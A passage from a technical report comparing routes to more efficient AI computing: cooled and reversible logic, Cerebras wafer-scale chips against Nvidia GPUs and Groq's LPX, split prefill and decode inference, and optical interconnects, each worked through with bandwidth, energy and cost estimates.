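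The US Department of Energy has a more ambitious target of a 100-fold gain within a decade and 1,000-fold within two. Mamaluy and colleagues argue that better digital transistors alone cannot achieve this, because one multiplication involves thousands of switching events. The 1,000-fold target also exceeds the central estimate of the limit for conventional chips.

### Cold chips and reversible logic

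Ho and colleagues' limit applies to conventional digital chips at ordinary temperatures. It excludes analogue and optical computing, which can replace many switching events with a single physical process. It also excludes very cold chips and reversible logic.

Cooling a chip lowers Landauer's minimum in proportion to the absolute temperature, but the energy needed for refrigeration cancels the gain. At −269 °C the minimum is about 72 times lower than at room temperature, and even a perfect refrigerator needs about 71 joules to remove one joule of heat. Cold superconducting circuits can still come closer to the minimum than ordinary ones. One experimental memory bit flips using about five times the minimum energy, as Amir reported in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (2026). Counting the energy for perfect refrigeration would reduce its claimed million-fold advantage over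 today's chips to about 14,000-fold, and real refrigerators need more energy. The device is also only a single bit, which is far from a processor.

Milder cooling takes less energy. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that the US defence research agency DARPA is aiming for a 25-fold gain in performance per watt from CMOS at −196 °C. If that target excludes the energy used for refrigeration, the gain would be at most 6.4-fold once that energy is counted.

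Reversible logic avoids Landauer's minimum by never erasing information. Its gates keep enough data to reconstruct their inputs, and the computer can run a calculation backwards to clear its intermediate results. The physicist Charles Bennett's original version of this method doubled the running time, but in 1989 he found a way to save time by using more memory (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Reversible circuits also need extra wires and produce unwanted outputs that take extra steps to undo, according to *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing such circuits.

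Today's chips use far more than Landauer's minimum, so a reversible chip must also avoid the ordinary loss of ½CV². Adiabatic circuits do this by raising the voltage gradually and then returning the charge to the power supply. The loss becomes

loss = (2RC/t) × ½CV²

where R is the resistance and t the time over which the voltage rises. If t is 20 times RC, the circuit loses only a tenth as much energy as a conventional one. In practice, some losses remain however slowly it runs, because the transistors stop conducting before all the charge has returned.

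*Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) reports simulations of such circuits. A simple gate used up to 5.2 times less energy than its conventional equivalent, a small multiplier up to 4.9 times less, and a more complex circuit that compares two numbers at most 2.1 times less. A companion study, *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026), found a gain of up to 5.3 times for an adder.

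The gate and the multiplier did best at 100 megahertz, about an eighteenth of the H100's clock speed. Łukowski and colleagues also assumed that the conventional gates switch in every cycle, as adiabatic ones must. If only a tenth of them switched in each cycle, the adiabatic gates' fivefold advantage would become a twofold disadvantage. The circuits in a busy matrix unit probably switch more often than that, so the true result may lie between these two.

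Measured gains are smaller. In August 2025 the London startup Vaire tested Ice River, a chip that combines reversible logic with a power supply that recycles energy. It used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. In eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*, co-founder Hannah Earley says Vaire deliberately kept the logic simple, using only shift registers and adders, and is designing a second chip for competitive performance. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept in April 2026.

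DeBenedictis counts about a dozen earlier research programmes that made adiabatic test chips, none of which led to a commercial product. He mainly blames the inductors that store the recycled energy, because they lose too much of it. Superconducting inductors could help small, cold chips, but he calculates that a chip like Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers of them.

Cost is another obstacle. Earley told FirstPrinciples that twice as many chips running at half speed can do the same work for half the power bill. But Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At those prices, a buyer who followed Earley's suggestion would spend $30,000 on a second chip to save $1,500. Even at a quarter of the price, roughly Nvidia's production cost, the extra chip would cost five times what it saved. The trade makes sense only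 if chips become much cheaper or the buyer cannot get more electricity.

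## What do wafer-scale chips gain, and for which work?

Wafer-scale chips can generate text for a single user about ten times as fast as a server full of GPUs. They keep the whole model in SRAM, so they avoid the slow reads from HBM that limit decode. But SRAM holds so little data that each machine can serve only a few users at once. For prefill and training, which depend more on arithmetic, wafers offer less performance per dollar than GPUs.

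### How Cerebras makes one chip from a wafer

Chip makers print circuits onto a silicon wafer one rectangular field at a time, and their equipment limits each field to 858 square millimetres. They normally cut the wafer along the strips between the fields and package each piece separately. Cerebras instead leaves the wafer whole, printing 84 identical fields in a 12-by-7 grid and running wires across the strips to join them into one chip of 46,225 square millimetres, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026). *Wafer-Scale AI Compute* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that moving data across a wafer typically takes a tenth to a hundredth of the energy needed to move it between chips on a circuit board.

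Every wafer has defects, so a wafer-scale chip that needed all its parts to work would almost never be usable. Gene Amdahl co-founded a company that tried and failed to make wafer-scale chips in the 1980s. Cerebras works around defects by making its cores very small and including spares. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with NVIDIA GPU-Based Systems* (Kundu, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) assumes one defect per 1,000 square millimetres, or about 46 on a WSE-3. Each defect disables a core of 0.05 square millimetres, so the total loss is about 2 square millimetres. On a wafer of H100s, whose cores are over 100 times larger, the same defect rate could disable 361 square millimetres.

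The WSE-3 has 970,000 cores. Cerebras enables 900,000 of them, and the chip's network routes messages around the faulty ones. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras orders custom masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch of wafers. This adds to the cost, but nearly every wafer is usable.

The wafer draws up to 25 kilowatts at about one volt, so it needs a current of roughly 25,000 amperes. If this current entered at the edges, the voltage would drop too far before it reached the centre, so 84 power modules sit behind the wafer and each supplies the area in front of it. Silicon and circuit board also expand at different rates as they warm up. Across 21.5 centimetres, the difference could crack a conventional package, so Cerebras had to invent a flexible connector to go between them.

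Cooling takes about 100 litres of water a minute at 21 °C. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks need less than half as much water per kilowatt and can use water as warm as 45 °C, so outside air can often cool it. Cerebras's data centre in Oklahoma needs a large chiller plant, and the machines' power figures don't include the electricity it uses.

### Groq's smaller chips

Groq also stores models in SRAM, but on chips of ordinary size. Its current chip, the LP30, holds 500 megabytes, so even a small model has to be spread over many chips. Groq's compiler schedules each calculation and transfer in advance, which avoids much of the waiting that usually slows down chips working together.

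In December 2025, Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire most of its staff, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball's *Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia now sells the LP30 in a rack of 256 called the Groq 3 LPX. The table compares it with a WSE-3 and a single B300 GPU, using figures from Nvidia and from Xie and colleagues.

| | B300 | WSE-3 | LPX rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 288 GB (HBM) | 44 GB (SRAM) | 128 GB (SRAM) |
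| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s | 40,000 TB/s |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 36 milliseconds | 2.1 microseconds | 3.2 microseconds |

### Why 2,600 times the bandwidth gives a far smaller speedup

Since each token for a single user requires a fresh reading of the active weights, bandwidth sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token

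At 16-bit precision, a model with 70 billion parameters has 140 gigabytes of weights. A GPU that reads 8 terabytes per second can therefore generate at most 57 tokens per second, while the WSE-3's 21 petabytes per second would allow 150,000. The model needs four wafers, but this does not raise the limit, because each wafer holds a quarter of the layers and a token passes through the wafers in turn. GPUs can instead split each layer and read the parts simultaneously, which raises the limit for eight GPUs to 457 tokens per second.

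Real speeds are far below the ceiling of 150,000 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 70B. When Cerebras opened its inference service in August 2024, it offered 450 tokens per second on that model (Willison, 2024, *Cerebras Inference*). The WSE-3 has since reached 2,000 tokens per second on a sparser OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, but even that speed would be only 1.3 per cent of the 70B model's ceiling.

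He et al. made a more careful comparison. They wrote their own inference software for the WSE-2, the previous wafer, and ran Llama 3 8B on it and on A100s, Nvidia GPUs made with the same generation of process. The ceilings below assume 16-bit weights.

| Hardware | Model | Memory bandwidth | Ceiling, tokens/s | Achieved, tokens/s | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 | Llama 3 8B | 2 TB/s | 125 | 78 | 62% |
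| Eight A100s | Llama 3 8B | 16 TB/s | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |
| WSE-2 | Llama 3 8B | 20,000 TB/s | 1,250,000 | 2,700 | 0.2% |
| WSE-3 (four wafers) | Llama 3.1 70B | 21,000 TB/s | 150,000 | 450 | 0.3% |

The WSE-2 had 1,250 times the bandwidth of the eight GPUs but ran only about ten times as fast. At 2,700 tokens per second, each token takes 370 microseconds, and reading the weights at full bandwidth would take less than one microsecond of that.

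Most of the remaining time probably goes to communication within the wafer. The 20 petabytes per second is the combined bandwidth of 850,000 small memories, each serving its own core. After each core multiplies its share of the weights, the cores have to add up their partial results before the next step can begin. A message between opposite corners of the wafer passes through about 1,800 cores, and a core can take 1,000 times as long to read a distant core's memory as its own, according to He and colleagues. Llama 3 8B needs several such exchanges in each of its 32 layers, and 370 microseconds leaves less than 12 microseconds per layer. When the researchers shortened the paths that partial results travel, the multiplications used in decode ran 2.5 to 3 times as fast on the same hardware.

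The WSE-3 is also limited by its arithmetic speed. It can do only 0.74 operations for each byte it reads, while decode with 16-bit weights needs one per byte. Even if communication were instant, a 70-billion-parameter model could generate at most about 111,000 tokens per second.

Larger models also lose time moving data between wafers. Each transfer takes about 5 microseconds on the CS-3, the system built around the WSE-3. This hardly matters with four wafers, but with 40 the transfers alone would take 200 microseconds per token and limit the speed to 5,000 tokens per second.

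Cerebras has reduced the delay in sending data from one wafer to the next to as little as 2 microseconds in its newest system, and now advertises more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 50 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a 50-trillion-parameter model would fill 568 wafers. The transfers between them would take 1.1 milliseconds per token, which would limit the system to at most 880 tokens per second even if the calculations took no time. The advertised speed is still possible if the system drafts several tokens and checks them in one pass, or stores the weights in fewer bits.

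### Speed for one user against total output

The same four wafers have 176 gigabytes of SRAM, of which 140 hold the model's weights and 36 are left for key-value caches. By Patel and Singh's figures, that is enough for about 27 users with 4,000 tokens of text each, but not for even one user with 128,000. A single B300 could hold the same model plus about 110 of the shorter caches or three of the longer ones.

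The wafers also cost much more. Xie and colleagues treat one wafer as comparable to 16 Nvidia GPUs, at about $1 million. A buyer could therefore get 64 GPUs, with about 100 times as much memory, for the price of the four wafers. GPUs use this memory to serve large batches, which increases their output.

Wafer operators also need to serve several users at once, but for a different reason. When four wafers work on one user's token in turn, three are always idle. Keeping all four busy takes at least four sequences at once, and keeping 40 busy takes at least 40. Each sequence needs its own cache, which takes up scarce SRAM.

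Wafer-scale chips are particularly ill-suited to long texts. Xie and colleagues found a median length of roughly 96,000 tokens in about 432,000 requests they collected from coding agents. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, they calculate that the price of 24 CS-3s would buy five GB300 racks. The racks would have 100 terabytes of HBM, while the wafers would have about one terabyte of SRAM. In May 2026, the largest model in full production on Cerebras's public service had 120 billion parameters.

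Wafer-scale chips would be more useful for models that need less cache per token. Xie and colleagues think the compressed caches of recent DeepSeek models could make wafers attractive even above a trillion parameters, given enough simultaneous users. They expected OpenAI's largest models to run at under 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, and OpenAI now offers GPT-5.6 Sol at 750, which is consistent with that.

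The evidence on energy is mixed. He and colleagues found that when running Llama 3 8B for one user, the WSE-2 produced 0.92 times as many tokens per joule as a single A100 and 2.22 times as many as eight A100s. The wafer therefore saves energy compared with spreading a small model over many GPUs for speed. Neither result involves batching, which would favour the GPUs, and even the 2.22-fold gain is far below tenfold.

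Low output can still be profitable if customers pay enough for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 advertised at 2.5 times the normal speed. Buyers who care mainly about cost per token have little reason to choose a wafer-scale chip.

### What the wafer gives up

Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts of a CS-3 and its companion server cost $450,000, of which the silicon wafer accounts for only about $20,000. Much of the rest pays for custom power modules, cooling, extra masks and conventional memory, which has become much more expensive. Larger production runs might therefore lower the cost more than cheaper silicon would.

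The advertised 125 petaflops also overstates what the wafer can do, because it is a sparse figure, for which Cerebras assumes that seven of every eight multiplications involve a zero. Ordinary language models have far fewer zeros than that, so the dense figure is the useful one. Xie and colleagues put it at one-eighth of the advertised number, or 15.6 petaflops. Reports on the newer CS-4 imply a ratio of ten to one, which would lower the dense figure to 12.5 petaflops.

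Nvidia's sparse figures assume that only half the numbers are zero, so comparing the two companies' sparse figures, as the table of H100 and WSE-3 specifications did, overstates the WSE-3's relative speed. In dense arithmetic, a WSE-3 equals about 16 H100s, rather than the 63 that the sparse figures imply. It does about 0.7 trillion operations per joule, half the H100's 1.4 trillion, although the H100 figure excludes the power used by the rest of the server. Sixteen B300s, which cost about as much as one wafer, would reach 72 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, 4.6 times the wafer's dense peak.

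The wafer's external links are weaker still. A CS-3 can move 150 gigabytes per second on or off the wafer, a sixth of what a single Blackwell GPU exchanges with its neighbours. This is because all 84 fields on the wafer have to be identical for the wires between them to line up, so any circuits for external links would have to appear in every field. The circuits in the middle of the wafer could not reach the edge, and they would take up space and block the internal network. At that rate, loading 140 gigabytes of weights takes almost a second, so the weights have to stay on the wafer during decode.

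### Why SRAM stopped shrinking

Cerebras cannot count on better manufacturing to give it more memory. Its first wafer, made with a 16-nanometre process, had 18 gigabytes of SRAM. The second had 40 gigabytes at 7 nanometres, and the third, the WSE-3, has 44 gigabytes at 5 nanometres. From the second to the third, the transistor count grew by about 50 per cent but the memory grew by only 10 per cent.

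An SRAM cell normally stores one bit in six transistors, four of which form a loop that holds the value. The transistors have to match closely. Random differences between them grow as transistors shrink, until some cells lose their bit or cannot be rewritten. Designers also made logic denser by using fewer raised channels, or fins, per transistor, but the densest SRAM cells already used one fin per transistor, so designers could not shrink them this way.

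SRAM cells are no smaller in the most common 3-nanometre process than in the WSE-3's process, and Xie and colleagues expect them to shrink little in later ones. SRAM already takes up half of the wafer, so adding more would leave less room for cores. One way to add memory without losing cores is to stack it on top of the processor. Nvidia plans to do this for a later Groq chip, and Cerebras has shown a concept in which a whole wafer of DRAM sits on the processor. Joining two wafers that heat up and expand is harder than stacking small chips, and Xie and colleagues doubt that it will happen soon.

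### The CS-4

Cerebras announced the CS-4, a rack with three wafers, in August 2026. Each wafer sits in a removable module with its own power, cooling and network connections. The wafer is still the WSE-3, but better power delivery and cooling raise its clock speed from 1.4 to roughly 2.8 gigahertz, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. This doubles each wafer's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth (to 43 petabytes per second) and external bandwidth (to 300 gigabytes per second), but its memory stays at 44 gigabytes.

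Cerebras bases its claim of up to 30 times the speed of GPUs on one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. It reports more than 4,400 tokens per second per user on that model, according to StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4*. Cerebras did not name the GPU systems, but the ratio implies that they ran at about 147 tokens per second. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, consider the claim fair. They put Blackwell GPUs at about 100 tokens per second with a reasonable number of users and 200 at most, and so estimate a lead of 20 to 40 times. However, they expect the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens per second on frontier models, assuming that the CS-3 reaches 2,000. OpenAI offers 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that they are too optimistic about the largest models.

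Cerebras's claim of up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3 is harder to reconcile with the hardware. Xie and colleagues expect a rack to draw 125 to 135 kilowatts, or 42 to 45 kilowatts per wafer, compared with 23 for a CS-3. Twice the speed for 1.8 to 2 times the power means at most about 10 per cent more performance per watt. That is consistent with a higher clock speed, which makes the same circuits switch more often without reducing the energy of each switch.

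The tenfold figure, which Cerebras bases on internal benchmarking, probably compares the CS-4 with the CS-3 at a speed close to the CS-3's limit, where the CS-3 can serve very few users and the CS-4 still has capacity to spare. The figure may also include GPUs for prefill, since adding them raised the throughput per megawatt of one Cerebras service fivefold. In either case, it doesn't measure a tenfold improvement in the wafer.

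The gain per dollar is better supported. Xie and colleagues expect the parts to cost about as much per wafer as before, because the new design has fewer components and is easier to assemble. Customers would get nearly twice the speed for the same price. Memory remains the obstacle to serving large models. DeepSeek V4 Pro needs about 20 wafers just to run with its full context of a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. That would cost more than $20 million and draw about a megawatt.

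Cerebras previewed two further generations at the Hot Chips conference in August and said it aims to double the speed of token generation every year, according to its *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026). It has not said how much memory the new generations will have.

### Splitting inference between two kinds of machine

When GPUs handle prefill and SRAM machines handle decode, each prompt's key-value cache has to cross a network, but the transfer can be quick. In Llama 3 70B, a 32,000-token prompt creates a cache of about 11 gigabytes. If four CS-3s each receive a quarter of it at full speed, the transfer takes 18 milliseconds, which few users would notice.

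Cerebras now has such arrangements with several GPU and accelerator makers. It announced a partnership with AMD in July 2026 (Shilov 2026, *AMD and Cerebras partner on low-latency, high-throughput AI inference*) and is also working with Amazon. The December deal with Nvidia starts with GB300 racks and CS-3s, coordinated by Nvidia's Dynamo software. Nvidia says the service will be available in Cerebras's cloud this year, and that the companies plan to use Vera Rubin racks, the successors to the GB300, with the CS-4 and CS-5 in 2027.

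Nvidia's own LPX can divide the work within decode itself. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which reads the user's cache, and a feed-forward part, which applies weights that all users share. Batching does little for attention because each user has a separate cache, so GPUs with plenty of memory handle it. The LPX handles the feed-forward part, where its fast SRAM helps most. Intermediate results must travel to the LPX and back in every layer. To keep both machines busy, the system divides users into groups, and the GPUs process one group's attention while the LPX processes another's feed-forward part.

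Nvidia projects that LPX and a Vera Rubin rack together will deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on trillion-parameter models. daily.dev's *Inside NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, a summary of Nvidia's technical description, gives the baseline as a GB200 rack, two generations older, with every user receiving 400 tokens per second. At that speed a GB200 rack can probably serve only small batches, so the advantage would be much smaller at ordinary speeds.

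Part of the gain also comes from the newer GPUs. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* that a Vera Rubin rack without LPX delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of a GB200 rack on DeepSeek R1. If that ratio held under the conditions of Nvidia's projection, LPX would contribute a factor of 6.5. But the ratio varies greatly with the workload. Nvidia reports in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that Vera Rubin racks alone achieved 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 racks on long coding tasks. Under conditions like those, LPX might add very little.

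In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, LPX generated 3,400 tokens per second on Google's Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of text, about four times as many as the nearest competitor. But StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that LPX ran on a private service before release, while its competitors were serving the public. The test also measured only speed, not output per megawatt or per dollar.

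One drawback of splitting inference is that the buyer has to choose the ratio of prefill to decode hardware in advance, and workloads change over the five or more years that the machines last. Reasoning models increased the share of decode by generating long chains of thought. Agents then reduced the need for prefill, because they can often reuse the cache from an earlier step. An operator with only GPUs can move them between the two stages. In the design by Nvidia and Cerebras, the GPUs can take on other work more easily than the wafers can.

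### Training on wafers

Cerebras originally sold the WSE-3 mainly for training, and at launch it advertised clusters of up to 2,048 systems and models of up to 24 trillion parameters. Such models don't fit in the wafer's SRAM, so a separate memory system stores the weights and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time. The wafer applies each layer to all its training data before the next arrives. Programmers therefore don't have to divide a model among many chips, which is one of the harder parts of training on GPUs.

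Kundu and colleagues compared racks of Cerebras and Nvidia systems that use about the same space and power. They found that the CS-3 had 7 times the H100's peak 16-bit performance per watt and 2.15 times the B200's. However, they used sparse figures for the CS-3 and B200 but a dense one for the H100. The table repeats the comparison with dense figures for all three.

| | Two CS-3s | 32 H100s | 24 B200s |
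|---|---|---|---|
| Peak petaflops in the 2025 comparison | 250 | 32 | 108 |
| Dense petaflops | 31 | 32 | 54 |
| Dense teraflops per watt | 0.68 | 0.77 | 1.26 |
| Price | $5 million (estimate) | $1.4 million | $1.5 million |
| Dense petaflops per $1 million | 6 | 23 | 36 |

On this basis the CS-3 delivers slightly less performance per watt than the H100 and about half as much as the B200. Its performance per dollar is a sixth of the B200's. Even if Cerebras sold its systems for the cost of their parts, they would only match the B200's performance per dollar at Nvidia's selling price. Kundu and colleagues did not time any training runs. A wafer might use more of its peak speed than a cluster of GPUs does, because it spends less time communicating between chips. But to match the B200 per watt, it would have to use nearly twice as large a share of its peak speed as the B200 does.

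They also calculate that a single WSE-3 with enough external memory could hold a model of 10 trillion parameters during training. But memory capacity is a poor guide to training time. Patel and Singh estimate that training Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take one wafer almost 13 years at full speed.

Large training runs therefore need many wafers, and the wafers' slow external links limit how many can work together. In each training step, a 16-bit weight enters the wafer twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass, for a total of 4 bytes. Each weight is used in about six operations per token. With a link that carries 150 gigabytes per second and a computing speed of 15.6 petaflops, the wafer has to process at least about 69,000 tokens per step to avoid being idle while weights arrive.

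Developers can't increase the number of tokens per step indefinitely, because very large batches use data inefficiently. Meta used batches of up to 16 million tokens to train Llama 3 405B. At that batch size, about 230 wafers could run at full speed. Their combined peak would match that of about 3,600 H100s, whereas Meta used up to 16,000. To run at full speed, a cluster of 2,048 wafers would need batches of about 142 million tokens, unless its operators divided the model between wafers and gave up the simpler programming. The CS-4 has the same limit, because its arithmetic speed and external bandwidth both doubled. Cerebras is developing an optical wafer, bonded to the processor, that could relieve the limit.

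## What can optical links between chips gain?

Optical links could plausibly speed up the training of the largest models by 1.3 to 1.6 times, and some other tasks by up to about three times. They save little energy compared with copper, but they let hundreds or thousands of accelerators exchange data at speeds that copper offers only within a rack or two.

### Why copper runs out

Copper wires lose more of a signal the faster it changes and the further it travels. In *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025) put the reach of an unamplified cable at about one metre when each lane carries 224 gigabits per second (Gb/s), and expect it to fall to tens of centimetres at 448 Gb/s. Extra chips can restore the signal along the way, but they use more power. Nvidia therefore packs each 72-GPU scale-up domain into a single rack.

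Chips also have limited room for external links, because the circuits for those links normally sit along the chip's edge. Doubling a chip's width and height quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter. HBM also needs edge space, and in the 2028 GPU that Bernadskiy and colleagues describe, it takes up two of the package's four sides.

As a result, links have improved more slowly than arithmetic. Madhavan, Carson and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* that Nvidia's GPUs became 2,358 times faster in ten years, while their scale-up links became 22 times faster. The first figure appears to compare 4-bit arithmetic on new chips with 16-bit arithmetic on old ones. Adjusting for that leaves a factor of about 590, still far more than 22. Both studies come from Lightmatter, which sells optical links.

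### Moving the optics closer to the chip

In an optical link, a laser supplies steady light and a modulator varies it to encode the data. A fibre carries the light to a detector, which turns it back into an electrical signal. Light can travel a kilometre through fibre with little loss, so nearly all the energy goes into the laser and the electronics at each end. The shorter the electrical path between chip and modulator, the less energy those electronics need.

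Most data centres use pluggable modules, which sit about 18 inches from the switch chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside optical and the battle for scale*. The signal degrades on its way to the module, so a processor there has to clean it up. "Linear" modules omit this processor and rely on stronger driver circuits in the switch or GPU.

Co-packaged optics moves the modulators into the same package as the chip. NVIDIA uses microrings, tiny loops of silicon that each respond to one colour of light. A small voltage changes which colour a ring responds to, which controls how much light gets past it. Each ring can encode 200 Gb/s of data on its colour. The first products put these optics in switches and leave the GPUs unchanged.

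Several startups want to attach optics to the accelerator. Ayar Labs makes small optical chips that sit beside the processor, while Celestial AI and Lightmatter have designs that can also sit beneath it. In Lightmatter's design, Passage, an electrical signal travels less than a tenth of a millimetre before it becomes light. One fibre can carry 1.8 terabits per second (Tb/s) using 16 colours of light. Connections can start anywhere under the chip, so the length of the chip's edge no longer limits how many there can be. Bernadskiy and colleagues calculate that giving a large GPU 32 Tb/s of optical bandwidth would enlarge its package by 23 per cent with optics at the side, but by only 3.5 per cent with Passage.

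### Energy per bit

The table gives their estimates of energy per bit, including the driver circuits in the switch or GPU. The last column multiplies them by 14.4 Tb/s, the scale-up bandwidth Nvidia plans for each Rubin Ultra GPU, to get the power per GPU.

| Link | Energy per bit | Power at 14.4 Tb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Copper within a rack | about 5 pJ | 72 W |
| Pluggable module | 21 pJ | 302 W |
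| Linear pluggable module | 13 pJ | 187 W |
| Co-packaged optics | 12 pJ | 173 W |
| Passage, under the chip | 4.3 pJ | 62 W |

The co-packaged figure is based on a 51.2 Tb/s Broadcom switch. Its optics use 241 watts and its lasers 118, or 7 pJ per bit in total, and Bernadskiy and colleagues assumed another 5 pJ for the driver circuits. The Passage figure combines Lightmatter's own number for the optics and laser with an assumed 2 pJ for the drivers.

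NVIDIA advertises a larger saving, with its co-packaged switches needing a fifth as much power per port as pluggable modules. If those modules use 16 pJ per bit without the drivers, as Bernadskiy and colleagues assume, NVIDIA's optics would need about 3 pJ per bit, less than half as much as Broadcom's. *Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025) cites a 30 to 50 per cent reduction in power per port, which is consistent with the table, where co-packaged optics uses 43 per cent less than a pluggable module once the drivers are included.

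Using less energy to move each bit can't bring a tenfold gain in either case. On an accelerator that draws 1,400 watts, links use 72 watts, or about 5 per cent. Replacing copper with Passage would save 10 watts, or less than 1 per cent. The saving is larger where optics has already replaced copper, but still limited. Polina Bayvel, a professor of optical communications at University College London, told Tom's Hardware that networking uses about 20 per cent of a data centre's energy. If networking used none, the same power supply could support only 25 per cent more computing.

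### Optical circuit switches

An ordinary switch converts light into electrical signals, reads where each packet of data should go and converts it back into light. An optical circuit switch instead steers the light itself from one fibre to another, for example with tiny mirrors. It uses almost no energy per bit and can stay in place when link speeds increase. The transceivers at each end still need power, and changing a path takes too long to do for every packet. Operators therefore set up the paths for a whole job, or for a phase of it. *MixNet* (2025) describes a design that rewires such a network during training to follow the changing traffic between the experts in a mixture-of-experts model.

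Google uses these switches in its TPU clusters to connect 9,600 TPU 8t training chips into one scale-up domain, according to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). When a chip fails, the switches connect a spare in its place and the job resumes from its last saved state. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives a target of more than 97 per cent productive computing time for TPU 8t, partly because the switches can replace failed chips in this way.

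The inference chip, TPU 8i, uses optical links to shorten the paths between chips. Google's older layout arranges 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 grid whose rows wrap around into rings. A message travels at most halfway around each ring, so the longest route is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. The new layout joins groups of 32 chips directly through optical circuit switches, which reduces the longest route to seven hops. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, say this cuts delays by up to 50 per cent when communication is heavy.

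They also report that TPU 8t delivers up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar of its predecessor and up to twice the performance per watt. TPU 8t has twice the scale-up bandwidth and up to four times the bandwidth in the wider network, but it also adds 4-bit arithmetic and other improvements, so better links can account for only part of the gain.

### What a larger scale-up domain could add

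Optical links could bring a larger gain by reducing the time chips spend waiting for each other, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which exchange data between experts in every layer. For GPUs like the B300, Madhavan and colleagues assume that links within a rack are nine times as fast as those between racks. Connecting more GPUs with fast links would keep more of the traffic between experts on those links. It would also let each GPU hold fewer experts, which frees memory for larger batches.

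Tithi and colleagues, at Intel and Georgia Tech, modelled the training of two such models on clusters of up to 65,536 GPUs. They estimated the average share of time that GPUs spend on communication that doesn't overlap with calculation:

| Network | Model with 1.8 trillion parameters | Model with 29 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Domains of 8 GPUs | 78% | 72% |
| Domains of 64 GPUs | 29% | 46% |
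| All-optical, equally fast everywhere | 26% | 30% |

The first row also assumes older GPUs, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Still, most of the improvement comes from the step to 64 GPUs, which Nvidia has already taken with copper links. For the smaller model, a drop from 29 to 26 per cent would make training only about 4 per cent faster. For the larger one, a drop from 46 to 30 per cent would make training 1.3 times as fast.

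Tithi and colleagues found that the all-optical network improved performance by 30 to 60 per cent across their experiments. They assumed that it carried 1.6 terabytes per second between any two GPUs, compared with 0.2 between domains in the conventional cluster. Their software predicted the speed of real training runs to within 10 per cent, but those runs used existing hardware, not the future systems in the study. Once all of a model's experts fit in one domain, making the domain larger brought almost no further gain.

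More memory per GPU can bring some of the same benefit as optical links, because developers don't have to split the model so finely and its parts exchange less data. In one experiment with 512 GPUs and the smaller model, the optical network's advantage fell from 30 per cent to 2 per cent as memory per GPU increased.

Bernadskiy and colleagues at Lightmatter predict larger gains. They modelled the training of a 4.7-trillion-parameter network on 32,768 GPUs, comparing copper domains of 144 GPUs at 14.4 Tb/s per GPU with optical Passage domains of 512 GPUs at 32 Tb/s per GPU. The optical system was 1.6 times as fast with 32 large experts, and 2.7 times as fast with 256 smaller ones, eight of which process each token. When both systems had 512-GPU domains, the optical system was only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, so the 2.7-fold speedup would fall by about half without the larger domain.

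This case is probably close to an upper bound. The copper system has to send expert traffic over Ethernet at a ninth of its scale-up speed, and developers can reduce this traffic by restricting each token to experts on a few machines, as DeepSeek has done. The comparison also measures training time for the same number of GPUs and ignores the cost of the optics.

For inference, Madhavan and colleagues modelled prefill on a version of DeepSeek R1 with 840 billion parameters. They assumed that optics would quadruple each GPU's scale-up bandwidth and enlarge the domain from 72 to 1,152 GPUs. Prefill was then up to 2.2 times faster for prompts of 8,000 tokens, 2.9 times faster at 128,000 and 2.3 times faster at a million. With faster future GPUs, the largest speedup was 5.7 times. The study covers only prefill and, like the training study, leaves out the cost of the links.

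### What measurements show

Tests on real hardware suggest that large domains help some workloads greatly and others hardly at all. The best result is the 4.4-fold advantage that SemiAnalysis measured for a 72-GPU rack, which used copper links.

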